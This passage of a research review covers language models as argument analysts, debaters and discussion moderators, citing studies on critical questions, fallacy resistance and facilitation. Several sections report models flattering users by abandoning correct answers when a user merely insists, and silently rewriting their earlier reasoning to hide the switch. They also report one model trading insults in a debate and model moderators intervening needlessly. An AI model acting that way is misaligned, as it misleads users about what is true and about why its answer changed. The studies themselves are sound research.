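To train and test the system, the researchers asked an OpenAI model for 4,000 arguments that followed 20 schemes, and five experts accepted 3,566 of them. For ten of the schemes, annotators then answered the critical questions, which had been rewritten as yes-or-no questions, and recorded their evidence. Agreement between annotators was only 0.42, so many of the answers are debatable.

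The table shows macro F1, on a scale of 0 to 1, for answering the questions.

| Model | Argument only | With the annotators' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral, prompted | 0.29 | 0.35 |

GPT-4 answered yes to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence interpret this as a tendency to accept arguments. Their interpretation fits questions where a yes supports the argument, such as whether a source is reliable. But in the gun example, a yes to the question about differences counts against the argument, so a tendency to answer yes can also make a model too critical.

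RoBERTa was more accurate but still got over a quarter of the answers wrong. If it is right three times in four and its errors are independent, it will answer all three questions about an argument correctly only about 42% of the time. It did worst on subjective questions and on those that needed good outside information, such as whether a similar case contradicts an analogy. Even its score of 0.74 depends on evidence that people had found, which a working system would have to search for itself.

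It would also have to identify the scheme. The classifier did this almost perfectly on machine-written arguments, with an F1 of 0.99, but almost always failed on real debate, as in the *Question Time* tests. Newer models with search might be much better at finding evidence, but they would still have to decide how much a difference or an exception matters.

### A model that questions its own reasoning

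A model can also apply critical questions to its own draft. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) bases its questions on Stephen Toulmin's model of argument rather than Walton's schemes. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the data), so he is presumably British (the claim). This step relies on a warrant, the general principle that people born in Bermuda were British at the time, which is backed by nationality law. Harry may have given up his nationality, which would rebut the claim.

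Because nearly all arguments have these parts, the same eight questions can apply to any problem. They include whether the premises rest on evidence or accepted facts, whether the logical connections are valid, and whether the conclusion is plausible. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes a plan with premises and conclusions, but no final answer.
2. It answers the eight questions about its plan.
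3. If at least seven answers are positive, it goes on. Otherwise it writes a new plan. After five failed attempts the pass mark falls to five, and after ten the model goes on with its latest plan anyway.
4. It follows the plan to answer the original problem.

The researchers tested five models on 20 reasoning questions and 20 mathematics questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended problems. In one question, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the model has to decide whether bananas cost more than both. Llama 3.1 got this wrong when it answered directly but right when it used the procedure. GPT-4o graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

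Every model scored higher with the procedure than without it, by about 5% on average. The procedure also beat ordinary step-by-step prompting in eight of ten comparisons and tied in one. It did worse only on reasoning with Nemotron, the smallest model with a published size, which scored 7.3 with the critical questions and 7.7 with step-by-step prompting.

Castagna and colleagues also tested two models with the plan but without the questions.

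| Model and subject | Direct answer | Plan only | Plan and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron, mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

The plan alone accounts for almost half of the total improvement. The rest may come from the questions, but the version with questions also allowed the model up to ten attempts, while the version without them allowed only one. Comparing the full procedure with a random choice among the same number of plans would separate the two effects. The gains are also small in absolute terms. For Llama on reasoning, the whole improvement is seven points over 20 questions, which could come from a single answer changing from bad to good.

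The scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others, and the researchers sometimes prompted it again when it had marked an answer down for being too long. They did this because conciseness matters little in a test of reasoning, but their own judgement may have affected the scores.

Counting positive answers is a strange way to apply critical questions, because one invalid step is enough to ruin a proof. A plan could pass with seven positive answers out of eight even if the model had judged its logical connections invalid. The model also evaluates its own work, so the same error that led to a bad premise may lead it to approve that premise. Castagna and colleagues found that the procedure made correct answers more likely only when the model could already produce them some of the time, so it seems to filter the model's attempts rather than add new knowledge.

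### Training models to reconstruct arguments

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* describes a way to train models, rather than only prompt them as above, to spell out an argument's premises, including the unstated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first looks for fallacies in a text and rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. It then translates the list into formal logic, and a separate program checks that the conclusion follows and removes any premises the conclusion doesn't need. Finally, Claude judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises, and tries again if it isn't.

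Most everyday arguments are not logically valid, so the procedure adds a premise that makes them valid. For your friend's argument, that premise would be that if Dr. Smith is an expert on sunscreen and says nobody needs it in May, then nobody does. The argument will then pass the program's check. The added premise states the argument's weak point so that a reader can question it, but it doesn't make the argument any stronger.

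The researchers reconstructed 3,175 arguments this way, and about 41% of the premises were unstated in the originals. They trained small Qwen models on the reconstructions and then on seven other tasks, such as comparing the quality of arguments. The extra training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score for judging legal arguments from 47.2 to 58.5, and its score on a logical reasoning test from 74.1 to 79.0. Training on the original texts without the reconstructions gave 48.6 and 78.3. The reconstructions therefore made a large difference to the legal task, while most of the gain in logical reasoning came from training on more arguments.

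A Qwen model of the same size, already trained to follow instructions, scored higher on both tasks without this method, with 65.4 and 81.3. Training it on the reconstructions improved its results on the other five tasks but lowered its legal score to 61.8. The method looks more useful for building a model from an early stage than for improving a finished one.

The researchers left the fallacious arguments out of the training because including them made the results worse. They attribute this to the small number of fallacies in the seven tasks. Because the models practised only on arguments without known fallacies, it remains untested whether learning to reconstruct arguments would help them tell a real expert from a talk-show host.

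## Language models as debaters bound by discussion rules

A model that takes part in an argument must itself follow the ten rules. Suppose a chatbot takes your friend's place and tells you that you don't need sunscreen today. It must let you doubt this without mocking you, give reasons when you ask for them, and keep those reasons relevant to whether you need sunscreen. It must withdraw the claim if its defence fails, but not just because you have repeated yourself more forcefully.

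Some experiments on AI debate don't allow debaters to concede. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt makes winning each debater's primary objective and forbids conceding. This makes sense when a judge decides the matter and each side only has to make the best case for its position, but it prevents two parties from settling a disagreement themselves.

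### Reasonable parrots

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", programs that produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) accept this description but call for more reasonable models. They want models to express doubts, rebut arguments and offer alternatives, so that users practise their own reasoning instead of leaving it to the model. They base the design on three principles.

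- **Relevance.** The model gives arguments that fit the task and its context.
- **Responsibility.** It consistently provides evidence for its claims.
- **Freedom.** It keeps the conversation open instead of closing it down.

None of the three principles requires a model to give up a claim it can't defend, although the ten rules of critical discussion do.

To show what is wrong with current models, Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT in April 2025 how to convince one's parents that one needs a new smartphone. They imagined a child asking. ChatGPT replied with a list of tactics, such as showing responsibility and finding the right moment, and offered to write a speech. The researchers find a fault at every stage of a critical discussion:

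- **Confrontation.** ChatGPT did not question the child's position, for example by asking how old the child was.
- **Opening.** It did not ask why the child wanted the phone, so the two had no shared starting points.
- **Argumentation.** It gave arguments for one side only.
- **Concluding.** The claim that the child needs a phone was never open to revision.

When asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, ChatGPT listed things to consider, including the child's maturity and the family's finances.

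The criticism is a little unfair, because the child disagrees with the parents, not with ChatGPT, which is acting as a coach. Its answer fails as a critical discussion only if an assistant should examine the claim whenever someone asks for arguments. That seems right for a child who may not need a phone, but a lawyer who asks for help with a brief would soon find it tiresome.

The proposed remedy is a single prompt that has the model play four characters. The Socratic parrot challenges the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts claims and arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers other perspectives, and the Aristotelian parrot criticises the reasoning and points out fallacies. Musi and colleagues chose several characters because one model does not hold consistent beliefs, and separate roles allow disagreement.

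The evidence consists of three short illustrative dialogues about the smartphone, one each from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Nobody measured whether the parrots improved anyone's reasoning. The parrots mostly ask questions, and the child never asks them to back anything up, so the dialogues don't test the principle of responsibility.

The conversations also suggest that the characters may break the rules themselves. Claude's Cynical parrot asked whether the child was "just wanting the latest shiny gadget". Casting suspicion on an opponent's motives can break the freedom rule. The child then said that all their friends had new phones and that their own was a bit old. Claude's Aristotelian parrot called this an appeal to popularity and ignored the point about the phone's age.

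### Answering a character attack

Keeping the rules is harder when the opponent has already broken them. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, took 97 exchanges from American presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the other replied. They had five models reply to the same attacks, five times each. The models replied as a generic debater in one condition and as the candidate, with background from Wikipedia, in the other.

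The researchers sorted the replies into rebuttals, undercutters and counterattacks. If Trump says that Clinton lacks the stamina to be president, an opponent could rebut the claim by citing her record of official travel, undercut it by saying that stamina has little to do with judgement, or counterattack by calling him a corrupt liar.

| Who replied | Rebuttal (%) | Undercutter (%) | Counterattack (%) |
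|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates | 59 | 9 | 32 |
| Models as generic debaters, average | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| Models playing the candidate, average | 76 | 7 | 17 |

Gajewska and colleagues treat the low rate of counterattacks as a lack of skill. They model whether an audience accepts argument A from speaker X as Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X), where ethos is the speaker's credibility and each factor is 0 or 1. In this model, a successful counterattack reduces the opponent's ethos to 0, so the audience accepts none of the opponent's arguments, including the original attack.

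The formula may describe how audiences react, but it is a poor guide to what they should accept, because it scores a valid proof at zero if it comes from a known liar. The models did better than the candidates by the standard of pragma-dialectics, which treats a personal attack that serves to discredit the opponent as a fallacy.

Some counterattacks are legitimate. Voters are choosing a person, so a past fraud is relevant if a candidate asks them to trust her with public money. The three categories don't separate such criticism from abuse. Gajewska and colleagues report that the models' counterattacks were often openly aggressive. Playing Trump, Grok answered a charge of embarrassing women by insulting one of them about her weight.

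The models also differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked in 2% to 3% of its replies and GPT-5.1 in 13%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1 did so in 23% to 26%, so restraint cannot be expected of every model. Gajewska and colleagues attribute it to safety training, but testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Two of the three raters, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, judged their own replies as well as those of other models. Both agreed moderately well with the human expert, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.63.

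### Giving way to a fallacy

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that tests in three steps whether fallacious arguments can make a model give up a correct answer. It has 1,952 factual questions, nearly all of which come with ten arguments for a false answer, each using a different fallacy.

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test ends, since it has no correct answer to defend.
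2. The model sees the false claim without any argument. If it accepts the claim, the test also ends.
3. The model faces up to three rounds of fallacious argument for the claim and answers the question again after each.

For example, the model may correctly say that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. It is then given the fallacious argument that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so the most abundant element must be silicon. If the model changes its answer to "silicon", it has conceded even though nobody has refuted its claim. The concluding rule does not require this concession, and making it is unreasonable.

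The table shows how often six models resisted all three rounds, averaged over the four sets of questions. The averages are calculated from the results for each set, because the paper's summary rows contain a few errors. Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were one.

| Model | All ten fallacies (%) | Straw man (%) | Equivocation (%) | Appeal to authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
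| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62 | 44 | 26 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 70 | 45 | 20 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 77 | 57 | 29 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 | 59 | 56 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 78 | 80 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 85 | 87 | 80 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that distraction and distortion are more dangerous to models than flawed reasoning. The results for the red herring, the purest form of distraction, do not fit this conclusion well, since DeepSeek-V3 resisted it 95% of the time and the largest Llama 89%. The models were vulnerable mainly to the straw man and equivocation, and the GPT models also to appeals to authority. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall but hardly improved on equivocation.

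Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points. A model can reason carefully from "experts have established this" and still reach the wrong answer if it doesn't check who the experts are, which is the first check in Walton's questions.

The arguments can also contain false evidence, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, invented facts to support each false claim, and the writers of the arguments could use them. A model that changed its answer may therefore have believed the invented evidence rather than fallen for the fallacy. Presenting the same evidence in an argument without a fallacy would help distinguish these explanations. The score is also generous, because it counts a model that answers "I'm not sure" as having resisted.

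LoFa tests only half of the concluding rule. The model's first answer is always right, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

### Giving way to insistence

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested both halves. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five collections, covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they picked questions that another model had answered differently and used that model's answer as the user's objection. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and the objection was right in the rest.

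Some objections were formal requests to assess a piece of reasoning, given in full, with half of it cut out, or reduced to the answer alone. Others were casual remarks. The last row of the table shows a different set-up, in which the model saw both answers side by side and judged between them, with no user supporting either one.

| Form of the objection | Gave up a right answer (%) | Gave up a wrong answer (%) |
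|---|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 45 | 66 |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34 | 52 |
| Formal, answer only | 16 | 32 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43 | 65 |
| Casual, naming the point of disagreement | 38 | 59 |
| "The answer should be C." | 76 | 93 |
| Side-by-side judging | 31 | 56 |

A debater who followed the concluding rule perfectly would score near zero in the first column and, when the objection contained good reasons, high in the second. The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were not simply obeying. But the gap was between 15 and 25 points for every form of objection, while the overall rate of giving way ranged from 24% to 85%. The wording of the objection affected how readily the models conceded much more than it affected their ability to tell when they should.

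Two of the three objections that give no reasons show this most clearly. DeepSeek-V3 gave up a right answer 3% of the time when a formal prompt contained only the other answer, and 70% of the time when the user wrote "The answer should be C." The formal prompt also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which may have helped it keep its answer. A model could also read "should be" as a correction from someone with the answer key, or as an instruction. It is sensible for an assistant to follow instructions, but in a discussion that means conceding to whoever is most insistent.

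This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the merits. All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini gave way more often to a user's full reasoning than to the same reasoning in side-by-side judging. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned 50% of its right answers in conversation and 26% as a judge. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) similarly reports that models became harder to persuade when they took the position of an outside observer. Someone who wants a model's honest view of an objection may do better to present the objection as a third party's, in a new conversation.

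The quality of the reasoning mattered too. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the user's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the model's when the model gave way and 2.6 points lower when it held firm.

When the models changed their answers, they seldom apologised. Kim and Khashabi found that they altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's view. In a critical discussion, the losing party openly withdraws their standpoint, so that both sides know what changed and why. A user who gets a smoothly rewritten explanation may not notice that the model had no argument for switching.

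The models in this experiment were current in 2025, and some of the models in LoFa are much older. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Today's models may therefore give in less often, but this is an improvement only when the objection is bad.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

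The easiest way to make a language model follow discussion rules is to write them into its prompt. Mastrothanasis, Kladaki and Alexopoulos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rhetorical Art*, did this with an early version of ChatGPT, telling it, for instance, to answer each point with a short counterargument. It could hold a debate, but it occasionally broke the rules and had trouble staying on topic in long exchanges. These were informal trials with an old model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models follow such prompts.

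A program can instead determine which moves are allowed. *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models* (Snaith and Wells, 2024) describes PrEFACE, a software library that relies on a separate program to run the dialogue and list the legal moves. If one legal move is to argue for a claim, PrEFACE gives the model an incomplete sentence, such as "We should take climate change seriously because", and prompts it for only the missing reason. In the paper's example, the model's reason is that ignoring climate change would have devastating consequences.

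The model can't switch to a different kind of move to change the subject or insult anyone. It could still put an insult or an irrelevant remark after "because", since the program controls the form of the sentence but not the content of the reason. Snaith and Wells leave checking that content to future work and report no experiment.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSUASIO, a debating platform that allows a rough comparison of the two methods. It uses rules that the computer scientist Henry Prakken published in 2006, which allow six kinds of move. The table lists the legal replies, slightly simplified.

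| After this move | The other side may |
|---|---|
| Claiming something | ask why, claim the opposite, concede, or question the claim |
| Asking why | give reasons, or withdraw the claim |
| Giving reasons | ask why a reason is true, concede it, or question it |
| Questioning a claim | assert the claim, assert the opposite, or withdraw the claim |

The second row contains the obligation to defend. If you ask the chatbot why you need no sunscreen, it has to cite Dr. Smith or give a similar reason, or take the claim back. The third row allows fewer replies than a critical discussion does. You may doubt that Dr. Smith is an expert, but the table has no reply with which you can accept all the stated reasons and still doubt that they support the conclusion, as many critical questions do.

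In the simpler version of the debater, the prompt contained these rules and the model wrote its whole reply at once. In the other version, a program looked up the kinds of reply the rules allowed to each of the opponent's sentences, and the model wrote three candidates for each kind, using separate prompts. The model was then prompted to pick the most persuasive sentences and, in another prompt, to remove repetitions.

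Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models, each in several versions. A debater won formally when the opponent either conceded the debater's original claim or withdrew their own. Crowdworkers also compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The table shows both results on a scale where the weakest of all 22 debaters scores 0 and the strongest 1.

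| Model | Formal score, rules in prompt | Formal score, rules in code | Readers' score, rules in prompt | Readers' score, rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Grok 3 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Coded rules improved Grok's formal score and lowered the other two. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the coded version also wrote many candidates and selected the most persuasive. Robinson and colleagues do not report the most useful figure, which is how often each version made an illegal move.

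Readers ranked all nine versions of the models above every student, but a student came first in the formal ranking and students took five of its top ten places. Robinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the models sound better than they argue. That may be true, but formal wins are a doubtful measure of good argument. Each model decided whether it had conceded, so a model that never conceded could not lose. The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in how willing they are to concede.

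The platform also discourages concession. The prompt used to pick sentences ranks conceding and withdrawing as the least persuasive moves, and every debater has the goal of persuading the other. The table of legal replies permits a debater to concede but doesn't specify when it must. A debate with no winner after 40 turns is a draw. To enforce the concluding rule, a system would have to recognise a failed defence, which takes judgement that a table of moves can't provide.

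Even for the moves that code can regulate, a model must first label each sentence as a claim, a request for reasons and so on, so that the program can look up the legal replies. In a test with 60 sentences, the three models scored only 0.60 to 0.62 on macro F1 at this, and often confused asking why with questioning a claim. Under the table's rules, a debater may answer a question by asserting the claim, but must answer "why" with a reason or a withdrawal. If the labelling model mistakes your "why" for a question, the rules allow the chatbot to repeat that you need no sunscreen without defending the claim.

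A prompt can mention every rule, including the ones on relevance and clear language, but the model may not follow them. Code makes a few rules much harder to break, mostly those about which kind of move may come next. The most promising approach seems to be using code for these rules and a separate model to check relevance and the state of the defence, although the checking model would make the same kinds of mistake as the judges that identify broken rules.

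### Whether a model can have commitments

The rules require a debater to defend or withdraw its claims, but a chatbot may not have claims of its own. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based ethics on the conditions of free and reasoned discussion. For Habermas, people who argue in earnest reflect on the norms they live by and may change their conduct as a result. A chatbot also adapts to what its partner says, but without this kind of reflection, so Monti denies that it is a proper communicative agent.

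Applied to the discussion rules, the objection is that a chatbot's concession is empty. When your friend admits that Dr. Smith is no dermatologist, they have changed their mind about something and may put on sunscreen, but when a chatbot writes the same sentence, there may be no view that has changed. Models gave way easily to "The answer should be C", which makes the worry more than theoretical.

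Researchers who build formal dialogues reply that a commitment need not be a belief. Robinson and colleagues define commitments as propositions that a participant has publicly taken on, and list them separately from the participant's internal beliefs. The program keeps a record for each side, adding a claim when the participant makes it and removing it if the participant withdraws it. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) uses the same kind of public record and traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Hamblin.

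On this view, the rules govern moves that anyone can observe. If the record contains "you need no sunscreen" and you ask why, the chatbot must give a reason or withdraw the claim, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. We already treat people this way when we hold a lawyer to what she said in court without asking whether she believes it. Musi and colleagues also partly avoid the problem, since their parrots mainly ask questions, and you can ask a good question without being committed to anything.

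The reply works for judging whether a model kept the rules in a particular exchange, but it leaves open whether the model understands the argument. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that models could sustain coherent debates and sway both their opponents and the audience, but could not show that they understood how good the arguments were or whether premises supported them. Such a debater may give a reason whenever the rules demand one, yet be unable to recognise that its defence has failed and so not know when to concede.

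A chatbot's public record also usually covers only one conversation. The chatbot may follow the rules and withdraw the claim about Dr. Smith when talking to you, then make it again to the next person who asks. If your friend withdraws the claim today, you can hold them to that next week, and they will probably stop repeating the claim to other people.

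## Language models as moderators of discussion

A moderator has no standpoint to defend. The two parties must follow the ten rules of critical discussion, and the moderator helps them do so but leaves them to settle the question. If you and your friend argue about sunscreen, a moderator may ask your friend for a reason but shouldn't supply one or say which of you is right.

"Moderation" often means removing posts. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, call this "content moderation" and use "facilitation" for taking part in a discussion to improve it. Facilitation covers more than the ten rules do, since a facilitator may also welcome newcomers, summarise the discussion or encourage quiet people to speak.

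The Habermas Machine, which Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, drafts and revises statements on social and political issues that a group might agree on. A critical discussion is meant to find out whose standpoint survives criticism, but a group can endorse such a statement without finding that out. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) calls its bot an "argument moderator", but the bot adds arguments that the participants have missed. This may well enrich a discussion, but it goes beyond looking after the rules.

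A model also lacks some of a human moderator's authority. According to *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), people in organised debates usually obey the moderator because misconduct can damage their reputation and keep them from being invited again. Anonymous users have much less to lose, so a model that can only post messages depends on their goodwill.

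### Four interventions and the rules behind them

Korre and colleagues found no agreed list of the interventions a facilitator can make. The rules of critical discussion suggest at least four:

- Ask for a reason when a speaker won't defend a claim that someone has questioned (obligation to defend).
- Restate a standpoint when the other side has distorted it (standpoint).
- Return to the issue when a speaker's defence has no bearing on the claim (relevance).
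- Name a personal attack that serves to silence or discredit an opponent (freedom).

In this invented exchange, a moderator uses all four. Ana proposes on a residents' forum that their street should close to cars on Sundays. Ben asks why, and she replies that it's obvious. The moderator asks her for a reason, and she says that children would have somewhere to play. Ben objects that banning cars for good would kill the shops. The moderator points out that Ana proposed only Sundays, and asks whether he objects to that. Ben says that the children already have a park, and Ana answers that the council wasted a fortune on the park's new gates. The moderator asks what the gates have to do with closing the street. Ben then writes that Ana only wants this because she doesn't own a car. The moderator says that this remark concerns Ana's motives, and invites him to respond to her point about the children.

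The moderator asks about the gates instead of ruling them irrelevant, because Ana may mean that the gates keep the children out. Models are likely to misread remarks like this. In the 2025 shared task on critical questions, many systems lost track of who was arguing for what. A moderator that makes this mistake while restating Ana's view itself breaks the standpoint rule, and readers may trust its version because it seems neutral. Asking Ana to confirm the restatement would give her a chance to correct it. None of the experiments below measured how often a model misstated a speaker's position.

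### A moderator that uses the rules

Only one of the systems tested in these experiments has a moderator based on critical-discussion rules. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a website where one person discusses a topic with two language models while a third moderates. The moderator, whose instructions draw on pragma-dialectics, sets an agenda, asks speakers to clarify vague terms, keeps them on topic, gently points out faulty reasoning and decides who speaks next. A fourth model keeps a list of agreements and open questions, and maps the arguments.

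At first the moderator struggled to enforce all the rules for taking turns, which are much simpler than the rules on reasoning. The researchers moved some of the turn-taking rules into code, such as the rule that nobody can speak twice in a row. Switching the moderator from DeepSeek R1 to DeepSeek V3 also made it more consistent. The rest of a critical discussion is harder to program. *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) turned critical discussion into a basic formal dialogue game, to which others could gradually add the more complex features.

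In a feedback form, all twelve people who tried ARGSBASE agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives. There was no comparison group, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the two debating models or the summaries rather than the moderator. The form also didn't cover whether the moderator noticed broken rules. There may have been few to notice, since the researchers had instructed both debating models to be respectful and collaborative.

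### Deciding when to step in

The other experiments gave models general facilitation guidelines or told them to keep the discussion civil. In their survey, Korre and colleagues describe timing interventions as a central difficulty. Waiting too long may let a quarrel escalate, but intervening needlessly can make people more hostile. Even experienced human facilitators are not confident they can recognise the right moment. Korre and colleagues recommend testing model facilitators on simulated participants first, since experiments with people are expensive.

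Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, generated 720 synthetic discussions with six open models. In each discussion, one model played both the facilitator and the participants, some of whom were trolls. The facilitator could reply or stay silent after every comment. One version of its prompt contained little more than an instruction to keep the discussion civil. Two longer versions summarised guidelines written for human facilitators.

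The facilitators intervened at nearly every opportunity, although they were told to do so only when necessary. The researchers also used software to score the participants' comments for toxicity. The average score was 0.184 without a facilitator. It was lower by 0.030 with the short prompt, and by 0.032 and 0.040 with the longer prompts. These estimates are uncertain enough that the longer prompts may not have worked any better on average than the short one.

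The drop in toxicity is weak evidence of how people would respond. The simulated participants were hostile partly because their prompts told them to react to provocation, and a model playing an angry user has no pride to hurt when a moderator corrects it. The same problem affects a simulation in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), in which less agreeable facilitators produced slightly better discussions, because people might leave a discussion run by such a facilitator.

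The excessive interventions are more likely to carry over, because they are the moderator's own behaviour. A second study found something similar using real discussions. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed excerpts of six comments to ten researchers in computational social science and to six open models. Both groups judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing. Most of the researchers usually chose to do nothing, while the models chose to intervene much more often, especially with encouragement. In the five clearest disagreements, the speakers were telling stories or exchanging experiences, and no human judge agreed with the models' majority verdict.

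Agreement with ten cautious researchers does not prove good timing, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with each other about the same excerpt. But a moderator enforcing only the rules of critical discussion would also hold back here, because telling a story about work breaks none of them.

The same study tested whether models could predict when the human facilitator of a discussion had spoken. Some language models predicted an intervention at almost every point and others at almost none. ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on such discussions, was more consistent and best at finding the interventions in all five collections. Even so, only 32% to 42% of the interventions it predicted had happened, so a moderator relying on it would mostly speak when the human facilitator had kept quiet.

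### Experiments with people

Researchers were testing moderator chatbots before large language models became common. *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion* (2021) distinguished a consensus that people reach by deliberating from mere agreement. Korre and colleagues report that simple bots of that period improved discussions by sending preset messages that encouraged people to take part.

Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with GPT-4 in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* Paid participants played the author of a controversial Reddit comment and exchanged three messages each with a moderator. One prompt told GPT-4 only to act as a moderator, another added techniques of nonviolent communication, and a third used Socratic questions borrowed from cognitive behavioural therapy. The participants rated how fair and specific the moderator was,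 and whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful.

The Socratic version scored best on all four questions. It was significantly better than every other moderator on fairness and specific feedback, but not on cooperation or respect. Observers gave the GPT-4 moderators similar marks for fairness and specific feedback, but saw less improvement in the users' behaviour. Each participant played somebody else and talked only with the moderator, so the experiment tested civility coaching more than moderation between two sides, although Korre and colleagues describe it as moderating a live discussion.

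Alsobay and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a facilitator of live group discussions. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each person had only some of the 30 facts, selected so that Myloria looked best to everyone, although the full set favoured Eldoron. GPT-4o facilitated some groups and an untrained participant facilitated others. Both were told to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Other groups saw only a written reminder to share information.

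| Facilitation | Everyone contributed a new fact (%) | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron (%) | Group chose Eldoron (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 60 | 31 |
| Written reminder | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| Human | 47 | 47 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 63 | 23 |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. GPT-4o addressed individuals directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, which may explain why more people contributed. But the groups didn't choose better. The differences in the last two columns could be due to chance, and many groups picked Myloria even when the facts they had mentioned favoured Eldoron.

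A moderator using critical-discussion rules might not have helped either. Everyone initially leaned towards Myloria, so there may have been no difference of opinion to resolve, and the rules require people to defend a claim only when someone doubts it. These groups needed someone to raise that doubt by asking critical questions.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a moderator that asks for reasons. In its larger experiment, 225 groups of three spent five minutes per round discussing how to divide real donations among charities. Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitated two of each group's three rounds. In one it summarised views and suggested next steps. In the other it spoke only when it detected one of six problems, such as drifting off topic, uneven participation or agreement without reasons. Its guidelines were for facilitation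 in general, but two of the problems resemble breaches of the relevance rule and the obligation to defend.

| Facilitator | Rise in agreement (points out of 100) | Messages from people | Messages from the model | Inequality in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 15.0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Summaries | 31.8 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 2.39 |
| Six problems | 26.4 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 2.14 |

Neither version significantly increased agreement. There was little room for an increase, because the typical group without a facilitator already agreed completely by the end. Groups had an incentive to agree, since those that agreed more had more say over the donations. Agreement is also a poor measure of a moderator's work, because people can agree for bad reasons.

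The model seldom asked for those reasons. It detected hasty or unexplained agreement 636 times. In 525 of those cases it chose to check whether everyone really agreed, and in only 63 it chose to ask for a reason.

The results on timing are more encouraging than those from the simulations. The model posted about four messages per round while the participants posted 14, so it can stay silent after most comments. Parisi and colleagues had it fill in a separate field on whether to respond and told it to stay silent if unsure, which may have helped. It still spoke too often for some people, and the most common complaint about the summarising version was that it interrupted.

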